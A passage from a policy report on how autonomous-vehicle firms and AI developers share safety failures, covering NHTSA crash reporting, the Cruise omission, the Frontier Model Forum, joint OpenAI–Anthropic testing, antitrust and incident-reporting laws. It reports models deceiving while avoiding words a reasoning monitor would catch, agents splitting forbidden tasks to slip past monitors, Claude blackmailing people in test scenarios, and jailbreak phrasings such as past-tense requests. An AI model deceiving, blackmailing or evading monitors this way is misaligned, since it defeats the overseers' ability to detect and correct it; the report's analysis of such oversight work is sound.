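- **Who might be liable.** A recording may show that a driver was looking at a phone, and a company that holds more data has more responsibility to act on it.

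Preparing the data is also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label it. Several interviewees said that identifying dangerous situations can take more time and money than solving them. A list of dangerous situations is therefore valuable to a rival even without solutions, and the same may be true of a list of successful jailbreaks.

An engineer at a parts supplier said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." This belief could prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, the firm with more data agrees to pool it only if its rival contributes enough. If every company believes its own data are the best, each expects to give more than it gets, and none agrees.

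### What the interviewees would share

Some interviewees were open to what they called "untrusted collaborations", in which companies share what they have learned without handing over their data. One company was working on federated learning for this purpose. Interviewees said that similar methods had improved algorithms in health care by 30 to 40%. The drug companies in MELLODDY typically gained far less, though the tasks were different. Several interviewees would also share more readily with universities. Doing so would improve their company's reputation without helping rivals much.

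Sandhaus and colleagues propose several ways to encourage sharing. Companies could add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing their sensor recordings or driving software. They could also help design standard safety tests, which would be in their own interest because regulators and investors would use the tests to judge them. Universities could act as go-betweens. Governments could require companies to share knowledge essential for safety while letting them keep their design secrets, and could help pay for collecting the data.

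The study did not test any of these proposals. The simulator would avoid exposing a company's software, but the interviewees said that much of the data's value comes from the choice of situations. Companies that help write a safety test may also favour situations that their own cars handle well.

Twelve interviews can show that a motive exists and explain how it works, but not how common it is. Even if the researchers had picked twelve people at random and all had agreed on some point, the share of the whole industry that agrees could be as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers instead recruited through personal contacts, and people found this way may be unusually willing to talk. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, whereas lawyers and executives often decide what a company releases. Sandhaus and colleagues add that the sample reflects a Western viewpoint,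 and that observing people at work would be a useful check on what they say.

### Who has to report a crash

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued a Standing General Order requiring a list of manufacturers and operators to report some crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed while a human watches the road. A company has to report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

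NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
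| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. This makes it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not investigating, although it doesn't have to look for crashes.

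Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. The amendment relaxed the order, although the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions speculation that the new administration would repeal it. Besides extending the deadline, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. When several companies are involved in a crash, they no longer all have to report it unless they have different information. This saves work, but it can leave NHTSA without a second account to check against the first.

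The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses because that would increase the reporting burden, which it currently estimates at 19,208 hours a year for all companies combined.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with the company's name, the car model, the month, the road conditions and a description of what happened. A company may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description.

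The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) reported in March that Waymo, Zoox and Aurora gave full descriptions of their crashes, while Tesla withheld all of its descriptions as confidential business information. Two months later, Tesla released all 17. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so Tesla's secrecy had probably made its record look worse than it was. But the descriptions also contained details that a company might want to hide. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the cars crashed while people were driving them remotely.

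NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021, but the totals are a poor guide to which company is safest because companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel. A company with 20 crashes in 5 million miles, for example, would have four times as many crashes per mile as one with 60 crashes in 60 million miles.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect, especially for driver assistance in privately owned cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while other manufacturers may not learn of one unless the owner complains. If the second company learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is eight times the first company's. In NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes.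 Its cars were unusually good at reporting their own crashes, so nobody could tell from the count how much more often they crashed. A company that invests in detecting failures can look worse than one that doesn't, which discourages detection, and counts of AI incidents would create the same incentive.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

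Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order required. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that this report and the follow-up on 11 October described events only up to the car's first stop. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a report on 3 November, although it had given NHTSA a video of the whole event before it filed the first report. SFist (2024) quotes the agency as saying that it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

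Similarly, the video that California's regulators first saw ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

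NHTSA's own penalty was $1.5 million. The maximum for one violation is now $27,874 a day, which comes to about $1.5 million for two reports left incomplete for 31 and 23 days. So NHTSA could hardly have asked for much more if it counted each report as one violation. Cruise told the agency that it had reviewed all its earlier reports and added missing details to four. The consent order also required Cruise to report regularly to NHTSA for at least two years on matters such as software updates, traffic violations and the miles its cars had driven in each postcode area. NHTSA could therefore demand mileage from every company.

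Cruise's commercial losses were much larger than the $1.5 million penalty. *Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that California took away Cruise's licence for driverless cars, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the incomplete reports, because the accident itself was serious and the business was losing money. But California cited Cruise's misleading account as one reason for acting, and losing a licence is a far stronger deterrent than the penalty.

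NHTSA caught Cruise's omission because it could compare the report with a recording. Witnesses and the injured woman could also have contradicted Cruise. If an AI model evaded its safeguards inside a developer's own systems, there might be no outside witness, and a regulator would have to know which logs to request.

### Did rivals learn from the reports?

There is little sign that they did. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for finding defects and says the reports have informed many investigations. No company has to read another's reports or act on them.

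A typical report also leaves out what a rival would most want to know. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Los Angeles in September 2026. A speeding SUV crossed three lanes towards a Waymo car, which slowed down before the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. A rival could build a rough simulation from this, but couldn't tell when Waymo's software detected the danger, whether the car could have avoided the crash, or what Waymo changed afterwards.

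None of Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees reported using outside data on crashes and near-crashes to design their systems, although NHTSA had been publishing reports since 2022. Companies may have read the reports for other purposes, and the study did not set out to measure the reports' effect.

Rivals probably learn more from recalls than from crash reports, because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy. NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise partly because the recall addressed the cars' behavior after a collision. After that recall, any competitor could test whether its own car would keep driving with a person underneath. A crash report helps competitors indirectly when it leads the regulator to find a defect.

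The order also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a video from Atlanta. Waymo installed a fix before recalling the software in December 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix, so in November 2026 the agency opened a review of 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

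### Why a leader publishes its safety record

Waymo publishes more than the order requires, including the miles its cars drive and comparisons with human drivers. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the cars had driven over 127 million miles, with 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Electrek calls the research behind the 85% figure independent, but Waymo employees wrote several of the main peer-reviewed studies. Others can use the data too. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports on a study that needed local mileage to compare robotaxis with human drivers city by city.

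As disclosure theory predicts, the company with the best results has the most to gain from publishing them. Good figures reassure passengers and the cities Waymo wants to enter, and make less open competitors look as if they have something to hide. They also encourage regulators to judge the industry by a measure on which Waymo does well.

A large fleet's results are also hard to dismiss as luck. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a company's cars have one, the company would have about 127 such crashes over 127 million miles instead of 508. A newcomer with equally safe cars and only a million miles would expect one crash. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have one or none over that distance about 9% of the time, so the newcomer's record would be weak evidence that its cars are safer.

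Waymo risks little by publishing crash rates because they don't reveal how its cars work. It has also released sensor recordings for researchers since 2019, but Sandhaus and colleagues point out that the industry's public datasets consist mostly of everyday driving. Voluntary figures also depend on what a company chooses to count. Crash statistics would not have shown that Waymo's cars were passing school buses. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data. AI developers have similar reasons to publish results from tests they do well on, but a rival trying to prevent the next failure needs to know which tests were failed and why.

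## What AI developers have shared voluntarily

AI developers tell some rivals about failures they would not describe in public. They do this mainly under an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and in 2026 they and Google began planning a body to set safety standards for the industry.

### What the Forum's members exchange

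The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members can share who the attackers might be and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

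Developers risk little by sharing a warning about a threat, because it describes what an outsider did. Sharing a jailbreak is more embarrassing. A capability of concern is probably the hardest to share, because it reveals to rivals how advanced an unreleased model is, and in Ding's model that knowledge leads them to speed up.

The agreement doesn't list incidents or near misses as a separate category. A developer whose model escaped its limits could report the weakness that allowed it, or the ability the model showed, without telling the others that the escape had happened. The agreement also covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions would probably fall outside it.

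The Forum had started with findings that were already public, which were easier to share because no company had to reveal a secret. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure the relevant researchers at the other companies heard about them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They share it confidentially, under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that a biology student and an attacker might both ask. This suggests members are willing to work together on some test material, which is harder to share than a single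 jailbreak.

The Forum hasn't published how much its members exchange, which of them contribute, or what happens to a member that contributes nothing. Felstead noted in 2025 that there were very few public details about how the sharing works, and the 2026 update added none on these points.

Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum is a reciprocity club. Suppose its six members exchanged 600 jailbreaks in a year. The agreement would look like a fair trade if each sent about 100, but not if one sent 550 and the others sent ten each. The second pattern is quite possible, given that a single platform supplied most of the indicators in the US government's automated exchange in 2024. Even equal numbers would not prove that the trade was fair, because members could be sending only their minor findings. The best evidence of reciprocity would be a member losing access after it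 stopped contributing, but the Forum has not said whether its rules allow that.

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. Because the Forum has only six members, a table of contributions by company would show whose models have the most known flaws, or at least which companies look hardest for them. But the Forum could publish the yearly total and the largest contributor's share without identifying any company.

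xAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with outsiders, starting with other companies that build advanced models, but it does not appear to have announced who will take part. A pilot of this kind would force it to decide what a newcomer has to contribute. It would also mean one more company that could leak a jailbreak, or use one.

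### Warnings about companies that copy models

News reports in April 2026 described another exchange, in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were warning each other about outsiders that copy their models through distillation. The copier sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If one developer blocks the copier's accounts, it can move to another developer's service, so sharing a description of the accounts or the pattern of questions helps the next target.

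Sharing information about who has been copying a model is much closer to banks sharing the addresses of fake login pages than to companies admitting their own mistakes, because it reveals almost nothing about the model itself. In the earlier example of quarterly exchanges with a one-in-four chance of detection, if sharing reduced a developer's payoff by 0.1 instead of 2, the discount factor needed to sustain sharing would fall from 0.89 to 0.12.

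A developer may have reason to warn a rival about distillation even if it gets nothing in return. A company that improves its model by distilling the rival's becomes a stronger competitor to everyone, so the warning also protects the sender's sales. The exchange shows that competing developers can set up a channel quickly when they face a common threat and have money at stake. It is weak evidence that they would use the channel to report their own failures.

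### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

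OpenAI (2025) compared the Claude models with its own on four main subjects:

| Subject | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the right instructions | Users try to trick the model into revealing a password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
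| Avoiding invented facts | Questions about real people, without web access | Claude models refused far more often and invented less |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that reward deception, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

On the tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but made more things up. The scheming results differed little between the two companies. Their precision was also limited, even with 100 runs, since a model that schemes 2% of the time in a scenario would show no scheming in 13% of 100-run tests.

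Most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's models on jailbreaks came from grading errors. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they found that the automatic grader had often scored a polite or partial refusal as compliance. These errors affected every model, but Claude more often. OpenAI disclosed them in its report, although the uncorrected scores made its own models look better. Publishing the results probably encouraged OpenAI to be careful, because Anthropic could have checked the transcripts and objected.

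The tests were also biased in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's red-teamers had written some of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. An attack designed for one model is less likely to work on another, so Claude may have had weaknesses that did not show up in these tests. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons.

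Anthropic's tests used long simulated conversations about difficult situations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Claude models were more cautious about misuse, but they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. The companies found no severe misalignment in any of the models.

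### What they learned from each other

It is hard to name a flaw that either company discovered only because its rival looked for it. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. That may be true, but a company has little reason to admit that a competitor surprised it. OpenAI did credit Anthropic's choice of situations as new, including tests of whistleblowing and of what OpenAI called "bizarre behavior". VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as similarly saying that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

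OpenAI's report gave Anthropic several specific weaknesses to investigate. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. For example, they refused to describe effective tactics for promoting racism but listed tactics that had worked "in the past". Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, sometimes made Claude perform worse. In one test, models had to act as maths tutors and not give away the answers. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with it.

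The two best models on that test failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority, such as a message from a "program director", but accepted claims that the rules had just changed. OpenAI's o3 did the reverse. A developer that tests its model only with attacks that worked on its earlier models could easily miss the other kind, so developers have good reason to exchange attacks.

OpenAI also noticed that o3's reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while it deceived. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would therefore catch o3 more easily. OpenAI published this finding, which is useful to anyone who builds such monitors, rather than sharing it only with Anthropic.

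The exercise required less of the companies than sharing their own failures would have. Each ran its own tests, so neither had to hand over an evaluation suite. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI ran its tests through the public interface. By cooperating, the companies gained the relaxed safeguards and each other's consent to publish the results. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, so it could say it had already reduced several of the faults.

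The two companies published on the same day, so neither could read the other's criticism first and then soften its own results or withdraw, which is a common problem in sharing schemes. Each also held unflattering results about the other, which gave both a reason to be fair.

Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the two companies tested each other's models, in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but neither appears to have published a second round. One successful exchange is not enough evidence that rivals will keep testing each other's models, particularly those not yet released.

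Anthropic has since released some of its testing methods publicly. Its *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create situations to test other models. Competitors can use Petri without sharing anything in return, but Anthropic can benefit from improvements that others make. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AISI built on Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. AISI wanted a more realistic setting because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

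### Do developers hoard safety research?

Published work cannot show how much safety research developers keep private. Some people who follow the industry suspect developers of keeping useful research secret for commercial advantage. Business customers pay for reliable models, so a developer that knows how to stop an AI agent from using a customer's computers for unauthorised tasks can sell that reliability for as long as its rivals lack the method.

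Fear of bad publicity is another possible motive for withholding results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in test scenarios, Claude had blackmailed people and had contacted the authorities when it believed a user was doing something seriously wrong. Much of the news coverage treated this as a defect of Claude in particular, although a company that had never run such tests would have had nothing to report. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such results.

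There are also innocent explanations, which may account for most unpublished work. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other projects. Many results are too small to be worth the effort, and publishing some would help attackers. A company may also keep a safety method secret for commercial reasons, because some methods improve performance too, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

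A developer does not always profit from keeping a safety method secret. A rival may discover the same method within months, and the company that kept it secret then loses the credit. Customers may also pay very little for protection against a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people whichever developer they bought from. Developers would then gain more from withholding methods that prevent everyday failures than methods that prevent disasters. In practice the two kinds of method overlap, because an agent that runs unauthorised tasks is both a nuisance to its owner and a warning sign of more serious failures.

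The evidence that developers withhold research comes mostly from former employees. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that much of its safety work was unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

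The DeepMind report is the stronger evidence because it concerns the reasons for withholding research, not just the amount withheld. If writing time were the only obstacle, papers that could embarrass the company would be delayed no longer than other papers. But the embargo applied to research in general, and the report doesn't show how often the embargo held back a safety finding.

Anthropic staff have described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurts the company commercially, though the company doesn't publish everything. In a joint 2025 paper, researchers at several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that monitoring models' written reasoning is a useful but fragile way to detect scheming. They urged other developers to protect this method, which a company trying to keep its safety research to itself would be unlikely to do.

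Developers keep some safety research private, and commercial motives probably explain part of it. To estimate how large a part, someone would need to see the unpublished findings and compare how long companies withhold findings that would help rivals and findings that would not.

### What antitrust law permits

Companies that withhold safety findings can also blame antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that antitrust law may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, though neither company has said so.

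Under US law, agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers are illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would almost certainly apply it to a warning about a jailbreak or a joint test of released models, and it is hard to see what customers would lose from either.

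The risk rises when safety information also reveals business plans. If a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model has failed a test, they learn that its launch will probably be late and may feel less pressure to cut prices or rush out a competing product. The developer could leave out the model's name and the date and still achieve much of the safety purpose.

Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which developers agree to stop work on some kind of model when one of them finds a dangerous ability. This may be among the most useful things they could do for safety, but an agreement to produce less is a classic violation of antitrust law. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety, and comes close to building AI that surpasses people at most valuable work. Felstead thinks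 it might be lawful for OpenAI to stop competing on its own, but helping would require an agreement with the competitor.

He proposes several safe harbours:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and limits damages to the actual harm instead of three times as much. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.
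- Congress could exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as it did for cyber threat indicators in 2015. The 2015 law may already cover some exchanges between developers.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could bring back their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a section on AI safety.
- A developer could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before carrying it out.

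Guidelines and reviews would be quicker than legislation, but they would not stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a version of the second idea. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes their bill as a narrow exemption for information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By September the bill had become part of the annual defence bill.

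Developers disagree about how much they need antitrust guidance or waivers to work together on safety. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, but in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The Forum's members signed their agreement without a special exemption. Antitrust law therefore doesn't prevent all sharing, though it may discourage exchanges that developers have not tried, such as tests of unreleased models.

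An exemption could also give the largest developers cover to discuss launches or agree on standards that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Felstead accepts that the industry already shows signs of concentration, and he wants to protect only good-faith collaboration. A law could reduce the danger by requiring companies to record what they exchange and let the authorities inspect the records.

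### The Standards Authority and the White House Accord

Lehane spoke on 15 September 2026, three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Lehane said the three companies had been talking for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that the talks began before the essay, so they were not just a response to the publicity it received.

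Later that month the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government.

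The companies are modeling the Standards Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, a government agency oversees it, and a firm that it expels loses its business. An AI developer that left the Standards Authority, or never joined, could go on selling its models. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

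Its standards for reporting incidents could matter most for sharing. If developers sent reports to the authority in a common format, and it passed the lessons on to the others, rivals would learn from each other's accidents, much as they learn about jailbreaks through the Forum. If the standards covered only what each company tells its own board or the public, rivals might learn little. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these the founders intend.

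On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

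Nothing in these accounts suggests that the signatories promised to share anything with each other. Each company agrees to check itself and to let outsiders check it. Auditors might find failures that rivals should know about, but the published commitments don't require the auditors to tell those rivals.

### Can the industry police itself?

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. Even companies acting in good faith have a reason to write standards around tests they expect to pass, because they also pay to meet those standards. They can also leave if a standard becomes too expensive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", because this has often had poor results in other industries.

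Supporters of the companies' approach can point out that a voluntary body could start work while legislators were still debating. When the talks became public, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year, and Trump was dismissing fears of AI as a hoax. Developers also understand their models better than any government agency does, and can change a test within weeks when a new kind of failure appears. Lehane cites airlines as companies that already help each other on safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives a commercial reason to expect companies to take the work seriously: "safety is how trust is earned".

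The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", and the Accord leaves room for future laws. One can support voluntary standards now without believing that they make regulation unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues take a position of this kind. They don't want to rely on companies to assess themselves, or entirely on governments' expertise and speed, so they propose independent auditors who answer to an oversight body.

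The nuclear industry's record partly supports both sides. Operators shared their mistakes, which critics of self-regulation might not have predicted, but they had a regulator, an insurer and shared liability. The planned Standards Authority would bring peer companies together without a regulator, at least at first.

For information sharing, self-regulation has one advantage over a mandate. A developer may tell a private body about an embarrassing near miss that it would hide from an agency that could fine it. But if the private body cannot penalise members for not reporting or check whether their reports are complete, it will depend on what they choose to send, as the Forum does.

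### Evaluators who review several rivals

Outside evaluators could learn about failures without waiting for a developer to report them. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models.

An evaluator with access to two rivals' systems could test one for weaknesses it found in the other, which neither rival could do itself. If METR found that one company's monitor missed agents that split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, it could try the same trick at the other company. If the trick worked there too, the second company could fix its monitor without learning that its competitor had the same problem. MITRE is in a similar position with competing airlines' flight data.

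METR's contracts determine whether it may apply what it learns at one developer when evaluating another. No developer could reasonably object to evaluators getting better with experience, but one might well object if they reused an unpublished attack or described an internal system elsewhere. If developers feared such leaks, they would show the evaluators less. METR could reassure them by assigning a separate team to each company, but the teams would then have fewer lessons to carry from one company to another.

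Strategic withholding could also become riskier if developers let evaluators read their internal reports, because evaluators might notice that a developer had found a serious jailbreak and never told the Forum. Even publishing only the number of such cases would reveal more about the Forum's agreement than anything now public.

Independence is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and audits at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The problem is real even though several of the paper's contributors work for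 evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. The paper also calls for rules that would restrain evaluators, such as requiring them to disclose who pays them.

Under the proposal, a full audit report would go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders, including competitors, would get only a summary or a redacted version. A developer might agree to let auditors separately warn its rivals about any flaw likely to affect their models too, since a warning would reveal much less than the full report.

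## Legal duties to report, and the incidents of summer 2026

Voluntary exchanges and outside audits let developers largely choose who hears of their failures. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that limit that choice. The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems. Of the three states, only California already had its law in force, and its officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

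### What the laws require

The three state laws are close copies of one another. They cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, since developers offer the same models in every state.

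The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out specific steps for doing this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act.

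| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
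| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are at risk) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are at risk) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
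| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| What rivals learn | Anonymised yearly summary, first due January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, first due January 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, first due by January 2029 | Nothing as a matter of routine |

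Under EU rules, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

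In all three states, every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold has to report, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a large enough model would break the law by not reporting, but it wouldn't face a fine.

Even for the large companies, the state fines are low. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and the state would discover a hidden incident a quarter of the time. The expected fine for a first offence is then at most $250,000, so the fine alone gives the developer no reason to report. Legislators reduced SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million in an early version to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The higher figure would not have been enough either, because in this example the fine has to exceed $40 million. The EU's maximum, the higher of €15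 million and 3% of turnover (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), reaches that level for a company with a turnover of about $1.3 billion. A developer caught hiding an incident would probably also lose customers, so these calculations understate the risk of staying silent.

### What a rival would learn from a report

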